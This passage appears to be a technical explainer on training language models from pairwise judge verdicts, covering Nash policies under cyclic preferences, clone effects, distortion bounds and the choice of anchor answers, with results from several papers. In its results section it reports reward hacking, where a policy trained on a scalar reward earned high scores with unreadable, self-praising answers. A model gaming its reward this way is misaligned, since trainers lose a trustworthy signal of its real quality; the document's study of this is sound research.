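None of these numbers can be positive, so c must be at least 2b, b must be at least 2a, and c must be at most 4a. All three conditions hold only if b = 2a and c = 4a. The only solution is therefore a policy that gives A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7.

In a cycle of three, each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, where the margin is the winner's probability minus the loser's. The margin is 0.2 between B and C, 0.4 between C and A, and 0.8 between A and B, which again gives weights of 1 : 2 : 4 for A, B and C. Improving an answer can therefore lower its weight. If A improved until it beat B every time, the margin between them would rise to 1, and A's weight would fall from 14.3% to 12.5%. The policy includes A to counter opponents who play B, and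 a stronger A can do this with less weight.

Social choice theorists call a rule monotonic if improving an answer never lowers that answer's probability. The Nash policy is not monotonic, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also notes, but Borda's rule is. Nash weights therefore don't reliably measure the quality of answers.

An answer can do well by the other measures and still get no weight in the Nash policy. Dudík and colleagues construct an example with five answers in which the fourth beats three of its four opponents and has the highest average win rate. The Nash policy mixes the first three equally and never gives the fourth, which loses to this mixture 51.7% of the time. Such cases seem to be rare. In matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled from search-engine data, the Nash policy included at least one Copeland winner more than 99.9% of the time.

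If there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy gives it every time. Ties can produce several Nash policies, but there is almost always just one. Linear programming finds it quickly for a small matrix. A language model has far too many possible answers for this, so the trainer has to approach the Nash policy through repeated updates.

### Measuring how far a policy can be beaten

The exploitability of a policy is how far above one half the best possible opponent's win rate lies:

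exploitability(policy) = max over answers y of P(y beats policy) − 0.5

It is enough to check opponents that always give the same answer, because a mixed opponent's win rate is an average of theirs and can't exceed the highest of them. A Nash policy has exploitability 0, and every other policy has a positive value. For the running example:

| Policy | Goal that leads to it | Best opponent | Opponent's win rate | Exploitability |
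|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Highest average win rate | C | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Always B | None of those above | A | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Always C | Kemeny's rule | B | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A, B and C equally | Nash without margins | A | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | Nash | Any | 0.50 | 0 |

The Borda winner here is twice as exploitable as the Kemeny winner, and both are more exploitable than choosing at random. But exploitability measures performance against the worst opponent. A trainer who knows that the model will face A, B and C equally often should still choose A, which wins 57% of the time against that mixture, while the Nash policy wins only 50%.

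### Keeping only the winner of each pair

Some versions of maximal lotteries use only which answer the majority prefers in each pair, not the size of the majority. A trainer does the same by replacing repeated verdicts on a pair with a single majority vote. In the running example, all three margins then become 1. Each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the Nash weights change from 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 to 1/3 each.

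If the original probabilities were right, this change raises the exploitability from 0 to 0.07, because the mixture now contains too much B and an opponent can gain by playing A, which beats B easily. If the probabilities mostly reflected how the judge words its verdicts, the trainer loses little. A language model's scores of 0.9 on one pair and 0.6 on another may not match the strengths of its preferences.

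Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018) proved in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* that the schemes based on margins are the only Pareto-efficient ones, meaning that no change to the policy would help some voters without hurting others. These schemes are also among the easiest for voters to manipulate. Manipulation matters if annotators care about the outcome and may exaggerate, but it matters less if a fixed language model provides the verdicts. Keeping the margins seems better when the judge is reasonably well calibrated.

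### What happens when answers are duplicated

A group of rollouts often contains several versions of the same answer. As training makes an answer more probable, its copies fill more of the group. The average win rate then changes even though the judge doesn't. Here is what happens to the running example if some of the answers appear more than once and every rollout is compared with all the others:

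| Group | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 | A |
| A, A, B, C | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.60 | C |
| A, B, C, C | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.53 | C |
| A, B and six copies of C | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.51 | B |

Adding a second copy of A drops A from first place, because C beats both copies. In the group of eight, B comes first because it beats C, even though B is the weakest answer in the original group. A trainer who rewards the highest average win rate within a group is therefore pursuing a goal that changes with the policy.

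Copeland's rule has the same problem. Each copy of an answer gives an extra victory to whichever answer beats it, so C wins if A is duplicated, A wins if B is duplicated, and B wins if C is duplicated. Kemeny's rule is only slightly more stable. It puts C first when the group contains three or fewer copies of C, but B first when there are more than four.

The Nash policy still gives C with a total probability of 4/7, however many copies there are. The copies have the same win rates against every opponent, so only their total weight affects the outcome. Dudík and colleagues regard this property, called independence of clones, as crucial for large sets of policies, which may contain many that behave identically.

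Real rollouts are more often paraphrases than exact copies, and the guarantee is weaker for paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can affect a maximal lottery no matter how similar they are. Suppose C and a paraphrase of C do equally well against A and B, but the judge prefers C to the paraphrase 51% of the time. Their combined probability is still 4/7, but C gets all of it because of that slight preference.

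Near-copies also distort a fitted reward. To correct this, Halpern and colleagues describe giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others when fitting the Bradley-Terry scores, so that ten paraphrases count about as much as one isolated answer. This makes the scores robust to near-copies, but the trainer must first decide how to measure the distance between answers.

The main theoretical argument for the Nash policy also requires independence of clones. Its second requirement is population-consistency, which means that if two groups of annotators would each lead to the same policy, their combined verdicts should too. Borda's rule is population-consistent but not independent of clones. Brandl and colleagues proved that no rule that selects answers without assigning them probabilities can have both properties.

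Rules that assign probabilities can satisfy both population-consistency and clone independence. Brandl and colleagues showed that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies population-consistency, a stronger form of clone independence called composition-consistency, and some mild technical conditions. Composition-consistency also requires variants to divide their total weight in the proportions they would receive if they were the only answers. The original proof treated the electorate as a set of fractions. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to ordinary electorates with a finite number of voters, but the extended proof still requires an unlimited supply of possible alternatives.

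This theorem should persuade a trainer more when the verdicts come from several groups of people, because pooling them is then a concern. When a single language model is the judge, there is no population to split, so population-consistency matters much less. Independence of clones matters in both cases, because the policy determines how many copies of an answer reach the judge.

### Strength of feeling

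A pairwise verdict shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose three equally large groups of users each have a favorite answer, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else. A fourth answer is a compromise worth 0.1 to everyone. If users always choose the answer they value more, the compromise beats each favorite with probability 2/3. It is the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy always gives it, and users get an average value of 0.1. Picking one of the three favorites at random would give them an average of 0.33.

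The outcome improves if users choose less reliably when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, in which the score difference between two answers is β times the difference in their value to that user. With a large β, users choose reliably even when the difference in value is small. With β = 5, a user picks the compromise over an answer worth nothing to them only 62% of the time, but picks their favorite over the compromise 99% of the time. The compromise now loses to each favorite in 58% of comparisons, so the Nash policy mixes the favorites instead.

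Gölz and colleagues measure the remaining loss as distortion, the highest achievable average value divided by the average value of the trained policy, in the worst case over all possible populations. Values lie between 0 and 1, and a distortion of 1 would be perfect. For the Nash policy, the distortion is exactly

d(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

and for the Borda winner it is at most the square of this number. Borda's true worst case lies between roughly β and that square when β is large. Some values are:

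| β | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash distortion | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The proof for the Nash policy takes only a few lines. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, with slope L = 1/4. Its average slope between 0 and β is ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, where σ is the logistic function. If U(x) is the average value of x, these two slopes give an upper limit on how often x can beat y:

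P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y))

Let x be the Nash policy and y the policy with the highest average value. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, so the left side is at least 0, and U(y)/U(x) is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals d(β). The proof for the Borda winner compares it with the best answer only indirectly, through their average results against other answers, so it has to use such a limit twice, which squares the factor.

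No method can do better than d(β) if each user provides only one comparison. For example, suppose β = 5 and 2.5% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Answer A then has an average value of about 0.025 and the others about 0.01, a ratio of 2.53. But the minority's strong preference exactly balances the majority's faint one, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50, and even unlimited data would not reveal which answer is A.

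The gap between the two methods widens when training has to keep the policy close to a reference model. The Nash policy's distortion remains at most d(β) compared with the best policy that stays equally close. The worst-case distortion of Bradley-Terry reward training grows exponentially with β. In the example that Gölz and colleagues use, almost all comparisons involve a popular answer C that the reference model hardly ever gives, so the fitted scores reflect how A and B do against C. B gets the higher score because a small group likes it very much, although A has a far higher average value. Since the policy can't move much probability to C, training favors B over A.

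This example depends on a mismatch between the compared answers and the reference model's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward training can be when the comparisons come from the reference model itself, which is closer to how many trainers collect their data. All these results also describe worst cases and assume that each user has consistent values, so they don't cover a single judge with circular preferences. The cycle in the running example is too strong for any population of consistent users to produce. The results are a good reason to prefer the Nash policy when a cycle comes from disagreement between people, but not when it comes from how one model weighs accuracy against style.

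### Narrow majorities

If 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B, the Nash policy always gives A, and so does a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A change of two percentage points would switch both policies to B. Kim and colleagues object that almost half the population never gets the answer it prefers, and that a small error in the data can reverse the result.

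When preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy can be less sensitive than reward training to small changes in the population. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three types of people whose combined preferences are cyclic. If the types make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population, the Nash policy gives the three answers with probabilities 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3%. Reward training selects the same answer every time, and a slight change in the shares makes it select another. The Nash policy loses this advantage when there are only two answers, because it then follows majority rule.

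Kim and colleagues propose a different goal, population-proportional alignment, under which an answer's probability should reflect the share of people who like it best. Picking a random person and giving their favorite answer would achieve this exactly. However, pairwise verdicts don't reveal the shares, since different populations can produce the same preference matrix. They do provide an upper limit. Everyone whose favorite is answer i prefers it to each of the others, so their share can't exceed i's lowest win rate against any single opponent, uᵢ. Kim and colleagues make each answer's probability proportional to this limit:

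probability of i = uᵢ / (u₁ + … + u_M)

where M is the number of answers. With a 51 to 49 split between two answers, this gives 51% and 49%. In the running example, the limits are 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C, so the policy gives A 37.5% of the time, B 12.5% and C 50%. Its exploitability is 0.06, slightly below that of uniform play. But the limits add up to only 0.8, whereas the shares of a real population must add up to 1, so here the probabilities don't represent anyone's share.

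Proportionality has a price even when there is a real population. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its share and also always give the Condorcet winner when one exists. They therefore add a parameter that gradually shifts the probability towards the answer with the highest uᵢ. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films:

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio of an answer's probability to its share of supporters |
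|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Proportional, shifted fully to one film | 0.78 | 0 |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 0.78 | 0 |
| Nash | 0.77 | 0 |

The proportional policy gave every film at least 49% of the probability that its supporters' share would justify, but won far less often. When Kim and colleagues trained a small Qwen language model on answers for users with different expertise, the trade-off was much weaker. Win rates stayed near 0.76 for all settings, and the lowest ratio of probability to supporters' share fell only from 0.143 to 0.127. They attribute this partly to errors by the language model that grouped the answers. The evidence for proportional training of language models is therefore thin, but the goal is reasonable for questions on which people legitimately differ, such as matters of taste, and less so when the minority view is a factual mistake.

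### Should a policy randomise?

Randomising may seem a strange way to answer a question, since a person who asks once gets only one answer. In the running example, the Nash policy answers B 29% of the time, even though the judge prefers A to B in 90% of comparisons. Brandl and colleagues concede that a lottery would be controversial in a high-stakes election. They consider it more acceptable for small, repeated decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch.

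Language models are closer to the second case, since they answer many prompts and usually sample their answers anyway. Dudík and colleagues also found that the Nash policy used few alternatives in more than a million matrices from search-engine data. It never used more than five, and in the great majority of matrices it used one or three. Those matrices compared ranking methods, though, and the results could differ for long written answers.

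A more practical worry is that noise in the judge can create a cycle and make the policy randomise for no good reason. In the running example, if B beat C with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, the Nash policy would give B 33% of the time and C 66%. At 0.49, C would be the Condorcet winner and the policy would always give C, so an error of 0.02 can change the policy a great deal.

Small errors in the estimated probabilities can give the trainer the wrong mixture, but they can't change its exploitability by much. If every estimated probability is within 0.02 of the true one, no opponent's win rate can be off by more than 0.02, so a Nash policy for the estimated matrix has a true exploitability of at most 0.02.

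A trainer who needs the same answer every time can look for the single answer with the lowest exploitability, which is the one whose worst win rate is highest. Here that answer is C, whose worst win rate is 0.4, against B. Its exploitability is 0.1 higher than the Nash policy's. Stackelberg versions of the game, in which one policy moves first and the other responds to its answer, lead to other goals.

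## Using an answer from the current policy as the anchor

After choosing a goal, the trainer must decide which comparisons to run. Comparing every rollout in a group with one anchor takes the fewest judgments, about as many as scoring each rollout alone. The policy itself can supply the anchor, either as a random rollout or as its greedy answer, which it produces by always taking its most probable next token. How much the choice of anchor matters depends on how consistent the judge's verdicts are with a single ranking.

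### When the anchor changes the ranking

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with a higher score is more likely to beat any given anchor. The ranking of answers is therefore the same for every anchor, and for an average over several anchors.

The anchor does affect how far apart the rewards lie. Here are the win probabilities of two answers with scores 0 and 1:

| Anchor's score | Answer with score 0 | Answer with score 1 | Difference |
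|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.029 |

An anchor that is too weak has the same effect as one that is too strong, so an anchor score of −3 also gives a difference of 0.029.

If the judge returned exact probabilities, GRPO would undo much of this compression when it divides by the standard deviation. But many judges only name a winner. The two answers then get different verdicts 53% of the time against the anchor at 0.5, but only 6% of the time against the anchor at 4, because both usually lose to it. Most of the judge's calls with a distant anchor therefore don't help distinguish the two answers. When the verdicts do differ, they favor the better answer 73% of the time with either anchor.

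In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) regard the compression as a benefit. If the policy's answers are much better than the anchor, the reward hardly responds to further changes, so the policy gains less from exploiting the judge's flaws on that prompt. Their argument concerns PPO. GRPO would remove most of this protection because, unlike PPO, it divides by the group's standard deviation. An anchor from the current policy avoids the compression because it is usually about as good as the rollouts.

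For judges in general, the ranking is the same with every anchor only if an answer that beats another also does at least as well as that other answer against every third answer. Suppose A beats B. With B as the anchor, A gets more than 0.5 and B gets exactly 0.5, so A ranks higher. If the ranking doesn't depend on the anchor, A must also rank at least as high as B when any third answer C is the anchor.

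No cycle can meet this condition. If A beats B and B beats C, the condition requires A to do at least as well against C as B does, so A must beat C, but in a cycle C beats A. The condition also implies strong stochastic transitivity, the property that Chawla and colleagues tested. The models that failed their test must therefore rank some answers differently with different anchors.

### A random rollout as the anchor

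*Writing-Zero* introduced Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which draws a new anchor from each group. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of rollouts, for example 16.
2. The trainer picks one of them at random as the anchor.
3. The judge compares each rollout with the anchor. It writes criteria for the pair and a critique, then gives both answers a score from 0 to 10.
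4. A rollout gets a reward of +1 if it scores higher than the anchor in every vote, and −1 otherwise. The trainer uses this number directly as the advantage, without subtracting the group's mean or dividing by its standard deviation.
5. The trainer discards the prompt if the rewards add up to more than 0.6 times the group size in either direction. With 16 rollouts, a prompt survives if between 4 and 12 of them received +1.

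The last step guards against an unusually strong or weak anchor, which would give nearly every rollout the same reward. It also guards against an anchor with a superficial feature that the judge favors or penalizes too much.

The developers first considered using the best answer from an earlier round as the anchor. They rejected the idea because the policy improves during training, so its new answers would soon be compared with an outdated, weaker one. A random rollout avoids this problem because it always comes from the current policy.

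### What the random anchor rewards on average

Let π(j) be the probability that the policy gives answer j. Ignoring ties and the filter, the average reward of answer i over all possible anchors is

average reward of i = Σⱼ π(j) × (2P(i beats j) − 1) = 2wᵢ − 1

where wᵢ is the win rate of i against the policy itself. A random anchor is therefore a cheap estimate of the result of comparing each rollout with many others.

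In the running example, if the policy gives A, B and C equally often, their win rates against the policy's answers are 0.567, 0.400 and 0.533, so their average rewards are +0.13, −0.20 and +0.07. Although each anchor alone produces a different ranking, the average puts A first, as Borda's rule does.

These averages change as the policy does. At the Nash policy, every answer has a win rate of 0.5 and an average reward of 0, so the random anchor gives the policy no systematic push. The Nash policy is therefore a resting point, though training isn't guaranteed to reach it.

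The result depends on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the trainer normalizes the rewards separately for each anchor, the advantages in the running example from the first section average +0.11 for A, −0.24 for B and +0.14 for C. C ranks above A despite its lower win rate because A does badly against C, and the division magnifies the rewards most when C is the anchor, since they are closest together then. A trainer who wants to reward the win rate should either skip the division or average the rewards over several anchors before normalizing them.

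The filter also changes the average. Suppose a policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, in groups of 16. When B is the anchor, A usually wins, and BRPO discards about 65% of the groups for being too one-sided. When A is the anchor, most comparisons are between two copies of A, and either copy could win, so BRPO discards only about 4%. The remaining groups therefore contain too few comparisons with B. This mostly slows learning here, but it means the reward no longer estimates the exact win rate against the policy.

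### How noisy one random anchor is

The average tells the trainer what the rewards estimate, but BRPO sees only one anchor per group. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of a single verdict on answer i has two parts:

wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) = variance of P(i beats j) over anchors + average of P(i beats j) × P(j beats i)

The first part comes from drawing one anchor instead of another, and the second from the judge's inconsistency on a given pair. With the three answers equally likely, the running example gives:

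| Answer | Win rate | Variance from the anchor | Variance from the verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.567 | 0.062 | 0.183 | 0.246 |
| **B** | 0.400 | 0.047 | 0.193 | 0.240 |
| **C** | 0.533 | 0.016 | 0.233 | 0.249 |

The total variance gives a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the win rates of A and C differ by only 0.033, so the policy needs hundreds of comparisons to learn which is better. With rewards of +1 and −1 instead, all the variances are four times as large.

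For a single rollout, most of the noise comes from the verdict. But the anchor's share matters more than the table suggests, because all the rollouts in a group have the same anchor. If a group contains five copies of A, averaging over them partly cancels the random errors in the verdicts and reduces that variance to 0.037. The variance from the anchor stays at 0.062, because all five copies tend to lose if the anchor is C.

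A trainer who can make more judge calls should use them on more anchors before repeating comparisons with the same one. Four calls on one anchor reduce the variance of A's average verdict from 0.246 to 0.108, while one call on each of four independently drawn anchors reduces it to 0.061. The difference would be larger with a more consistent judge, because a larger share of the noise would then come from the choice of anchor.

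*Writing-Zero* tried the first option and judged each pair twice. The model's score on the paper's test set rose only from 3.84 to 3.86. The paper doesn't report a run with several anchors per group.

### Do the advantages average to zero?

*Writing-Zero* justifies the missing normalization by stating that the advantages have an expected value of zero. If the judge never declares a tie, this is correct for every rollout except the anchor. Two rollouts from the same policy are interchangeable before the judge sees them, so each is equally likely to win. This reasoning also holds when the judge's preferences are cyclic.

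The advantages within a single group don't necessarily add up to zero. A strong anchor produces advantages of mostly −1, and a weak one mostly +1. Even after filtering, a group's average advantage can be as high as +0.5 or as low as −0.5. These imbalances cancel out over many anchors, but until then they add noise that GRPO would remove by subtracting the group's mean.

The rule for ties breaks the balance even on average. If a share t of comparisons ends in a tie, a rollout gets +1 with probability (1 − t)/2 and −1 with probability (1 + t)/2, so

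average advantage = −t

Repeated votes have a similar effect, since a rollout must win all of them to get +1. If two votes on each pair disagree 20% of the time, the average advantage is −0.2. The formula also assigns −1 to the anchor, since it can't score higher than itself. If the trainer keeps the anchor in the update, the average advantage in a group of 16 is −0.06 even without other ties.

*Writing-Zero* doesn't report how often its judge declares a tie, though exact ties may be rare because the judge can give fractional scores. In a later training run with a different judge, Jia and colleagues found that the share of comparisons marked "Same" rose from about 30% to 45% in the first 70 steps and then levelled off. On four benchmarks, the same judge marked 6 to 20% of comparisons "Same". They attribute the higher rate in training to the similarity of rollouts from a single policy. If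 45% of comparisons ended in a tie under BRPO's rule, the rewards in a group of 16 would add up to about −8 on average, not far from the −10 at which BRPO discards the prompt.

A constant shift in the advantages does little systematic harm. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so shifting every answer's advantage equally has no effect on the average update. In a finite group of sampled answers, the shift makes the update noisier and moves some probability from those answers to others.

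The more serious problem is that some answers tie more often than others. Suppose answer X wins half its comparisons and loses the other half, while answer Y wins 25%, ties 60% and loses 15%. Y is slightly better by most standards because it wins more often than it loses, but its average reward is −0.5, while X's is 0. The rule favors answers that differ from the policy's other answers over good answers that resemble them.

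Giving ties a reward of 0 fixes both problems. X still gets 0, Y gets +0.10, and the average over the policy returns to zero. *Writing-Zero* leaves open whether inconsistent votes should earn 0 or −1, and 0 seems the better default.

### The greedy answer as the anchor

To get a greedy anchor, the trainer runs the policy once at temperature zero and samples the rollouts as usual. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a temperature of 0.8 to keep the rollouts varied. The greedy answer isn't always the policy's most probable answer. If the most probable first word leads to many different continuations, each complete answer that begins with it may be less likely than an answer that begins with another word.

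*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of this method and uses it as a baseline. The judge compares a rollout with the greedy answer, and the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the token naming the rollout as the winner. *GRAM* (2025), a reward model, uses a similar reward between 0 and 1. The language model writes the reference answer, and *GRAM* doesn't depend on a particular way of choosing it.

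The main benefit is lower variance. The anchor stays the same as long as the policy does, which removes the first part of the variance calculated above but not the noise in the verdicts. For answer A in the running example, the part removed is about a quarter of the total.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a complete system this way. Their method, Rubric-ARM, trains one model to write criteria for each prompt and another to judge answers by them. During policy training, the judge compares each rollout with the policy's greedy answer in both orders, using the same criteria. The reward is 1 if the rollout wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore gives every rollout 0.5.

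GRPO with Rubric-ARM as the judge raised a small Qwen model's average score on tests of instruction following and general helpfulness from 46.8 to 55.4. With RM-R1 as the judge, the score rose to 52.3. These results are evidence that training can succeed with a greedy anchor, but they provide little evidence about the choice of anchor because the comparison is between judges.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to deal with position bias that uses less compute and works with any scheme that has one anchor per prompt. For each prompt, the trainer decides once whether the anchor or the rollout comes first, and uses that order for the whole group. Position then helps or hurts every rollout equally. In a Bradley-Terry model with a fixed bonus for the first answer, this is equivalent to making the anchor slightly stronger or weaker, so the ranking of the rollouts stays the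 same. The method works less well if the bias depends on the content of the answers.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that comparison with a single anchor measures how far each rollout exceeds the anchor but can miss small differences between two rollouts. Rubric-ARM, for example, has only three possible rewards, so all rollouts that clearly beat the greedy answer tie for first place. Probabilities offer finer distinctions in principle, but Wang and colleagues report that they often collapse when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. The Beam developers had a related problem, with near-maximal rewards going to answers that were hardly better than the anchor or no better.

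### A greedy anchor inside a cycle

When preferences are cyclic, replacing a random anchor with the greedy answer reduces noise but changes what the policy learns. The reward then estimates the win rate against that one answer instead of the win rate against the policy.

Suppose the policy in the running example gives A most often, so A is also its greedy answer. Training then makes C more probable, because C beats A. Once C becomes the greedy answer, training makes B more probable, and once B becomes the greedy answer, the policy starts moving back towards A.

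The greedy anchor changes with the policy, as a random one does, but it can move the policy around the cycle. It moves the policy away even from the Nash policy, where C is the greedy answer because it has the highest probability, 4/7. The rewards there are 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, and their average under the policy is 0.5. Training therefore makes B more probable and A less probable. With a random anchor, the average update at the Nash policy is zero.

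How often this happens is unclear. A long greedy answer may change only in its wording from one step to the next, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model may stop the policy before it completes a cycle. None of the papers on the systems above reports how the greedy answers changed during training or whether the judge's preferences among them were cyclic.

If the judge passes the test for cycles and strong stochastic transitivity on the trainer's own prompts, the greedy answer is a sensible anchor. Otherwise, several random rollouts are safer, since they keep the reward close to the win rate against the policy and add less noise than a single random anchor.

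### What the training results show

*Writing-Zero* compared BRPO and its pairwise judge with GRPO and a scalar reward model, which scores one answer at a time. The developers started from a pretrained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and from an in-house model they had already fine-tuned on examples. Their own test set has 211 requests, mostly in Chinese. A separate reward model trained on human preferences for that set graded the answers. WritingBench is a public benchmark.

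| Starting model | Further training | Own test set | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Pretrained | Scalar reward, GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Pretrained | Pairwise judge, BRPO | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned | Scalar reward, GRPO | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned | Pairwise judge, BRPO | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The two tests disagree about which method is better. The developers attribute the 8.87 to reward hacking, meaning the policy learned to earn high rewards without writing well. They saw some of its answers become unreadable early in training, and WritingBench apparently did not penalize this. That is a good reason to distrust the 8.87, but it is less clear that it explains the smaller difference between the two fine-tuned models.

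Answer lengths support the claim that BRPO led to less reward hacking. When training started from the pretrained model, BRPO's answers were on average 31% shorter than the scalar-reward model's, and the passages in which the model explained how well it had met the request were 86% shorter.

Human raters also compared the fine-tuned models on 166 requests. They preferred the BRPO model to its starting point 47 times and the starting point 13 times, with 106 ties, which is strong evidence that training helped. Against the model trained with a scalar reward, the BRPO model won 28 times and lost 18 times, with 120 ties. This difference could easily be chance, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time if the models were equally good.

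Surprisingly, the pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar reward model. In two in-house writing tests, it agreed with human preferences on 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs, while the scalar model reached 64.7% and 62.8%. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers evidently doesn't determine how well a reward works in training, where the policy can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

But the experiment can't show why BRPO did better. The scalar model learned from about 200,000 preference pairs on many subjects, while the pairwise judge trained on about 10,000 selected writing pairs and wrote a critique before each verdict. The two methods also differ in rewards, normalization and prompt filtering. The judge and the anchor scheme changed together, so the results don't isolate the effect of a random anchor.

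Jia and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with their judge OpenRS, whose graded scores replace BRPO's +1 and −1. All three runs used the same starting policy and training data. The second run used the OpenRS principles to score each answer alone, and the third compared each rollout with a random anchor from its group:

| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | OpenRS, one answer at a time | OpenRS, pairwise |
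|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| **Average** | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Switching from single scores to pairwise comparison added 1.9 points, almost twice the gain from replacing the scalar model with single OpenRS scores. But JudgeMark-v2 and IFScale account for about four fifths of that increase, and the EQ-Bench score fell slightly. Jia and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. The gain may also come from the better criteria that OpenRS writes when it is given two answers, in which case it would be weak evidence about the anchor.

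Using one anchor per group is attractive because scoring is slow. In their timings, scoring took 45% of each training step even with 128 GPUs running the judge, more than generating the rollouts did. Comparing every pair in a group of eight would take four times as many comparisons as using one anchor. If scoring time grew in proportion, each step would take about 2.3 times as long.

Measuring the effect of the anchor requires keeping the judge fixed and changing only the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues did this for a greedy anchor and got a win rate of 27.8% on travel-planning tasks, compared with 32.9% when they compared every pair. They didn't test a random anchor, and *ArenaFlow* (2026), which builds on their method, uses the greedy answer only to arrange the first round of a tournament. The choice between a random and a greedy anchor therefore depends mainly on the calculations above.

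## Using fixed answers as anchors

A trainer can also collect the anchors before training starts and never change them. Every rollout for a prompt is then compared with the same stored answers, so a given reward means the same thing late in training as it did at the start. Fixed anchors can also come from a model stronger than the policy. But the policy may improve until it beats them almost every time, and if the judge's preferences are cyclic, the choice of anchors determines which answer training favors.

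### One reference answer per prompt

The simplest version stores one good answer for each prompt as the anchor. Xu and colleagues call this answer the "ground truth" in their pairwise framework for PPO, though no person writes or checks it. They sample n answers from the model that training starts from, score each one separately with a reward model, and keep the best. During training, the judge estimates how likely the rollout is to beat the anchor, once in each presentation order. The reward is the average of the two estimates, so a rollout identical to the anchor gets exactly 0.5.

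To find out how good the anchor should be, they varied n and averaged the trained policy's scores on in-house tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding and other skills:

| Anchor | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| A single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better anchors helped up to n = 30. Xu and colleagues attribute the later decline to the reward model, whose top scores become less trustworthy as the number of answers grows, though a half-point drop could also be noise. Surprisingly, the worst of five answers made a better anchor than a single sample. Their explanation is that a single sample may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so the same reward means different things on different prompts. This probably matters less under GRPO, which compares each reward only with others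 for the same prompt.

What happens when the policy outgrows the anchor depends on the form of the verdict. If the judge only names a winner, more and more groups become useless. Suppose each of eight rollouts beats the anchor with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Chance that a rollout wins | Groups with eight identical verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% |
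| 98% | 85% |

When every rollout in a group gets the same verdict against the anchor, the group affects the policy only through the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If seven rollouts win and one loses, GRPO gives the loser an advantage of −2.65 and each winner +0.38. Once the policy beats the anchor almost every time, training therefore consists largely of penalizing rare losses, some of which will be the judge's mistakes.

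A stronger anchor delays the problem but creates another early in training. *Writing-RL* (2025), which trains models to write long texts, tested references of different strengths. When the model had generated the references itself, it soon won nearly every comparison and stopped improving. With the best available references, it won so rarely at first that training became unstable. A fixed reference can't adapt to the policy, which is why *Writing-Zero* doesn't reuse answers from earlier rounds.

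Still, one reference can work better than none. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared their method with a baseline that rewarded each rollout with 1 if a judge preferred it to an answer by GPT-4o and 0 otherwise. In another baseline, the same judge scored each rollout alone from 1 to 10. Using the reference raised the average over five benchmarks from 35.8 to 39.9 for a Llama model and from 63.0 to 67.0 for a Qwen model, although both models did slightly worse on creative writing and on one version of Arena-Hard.

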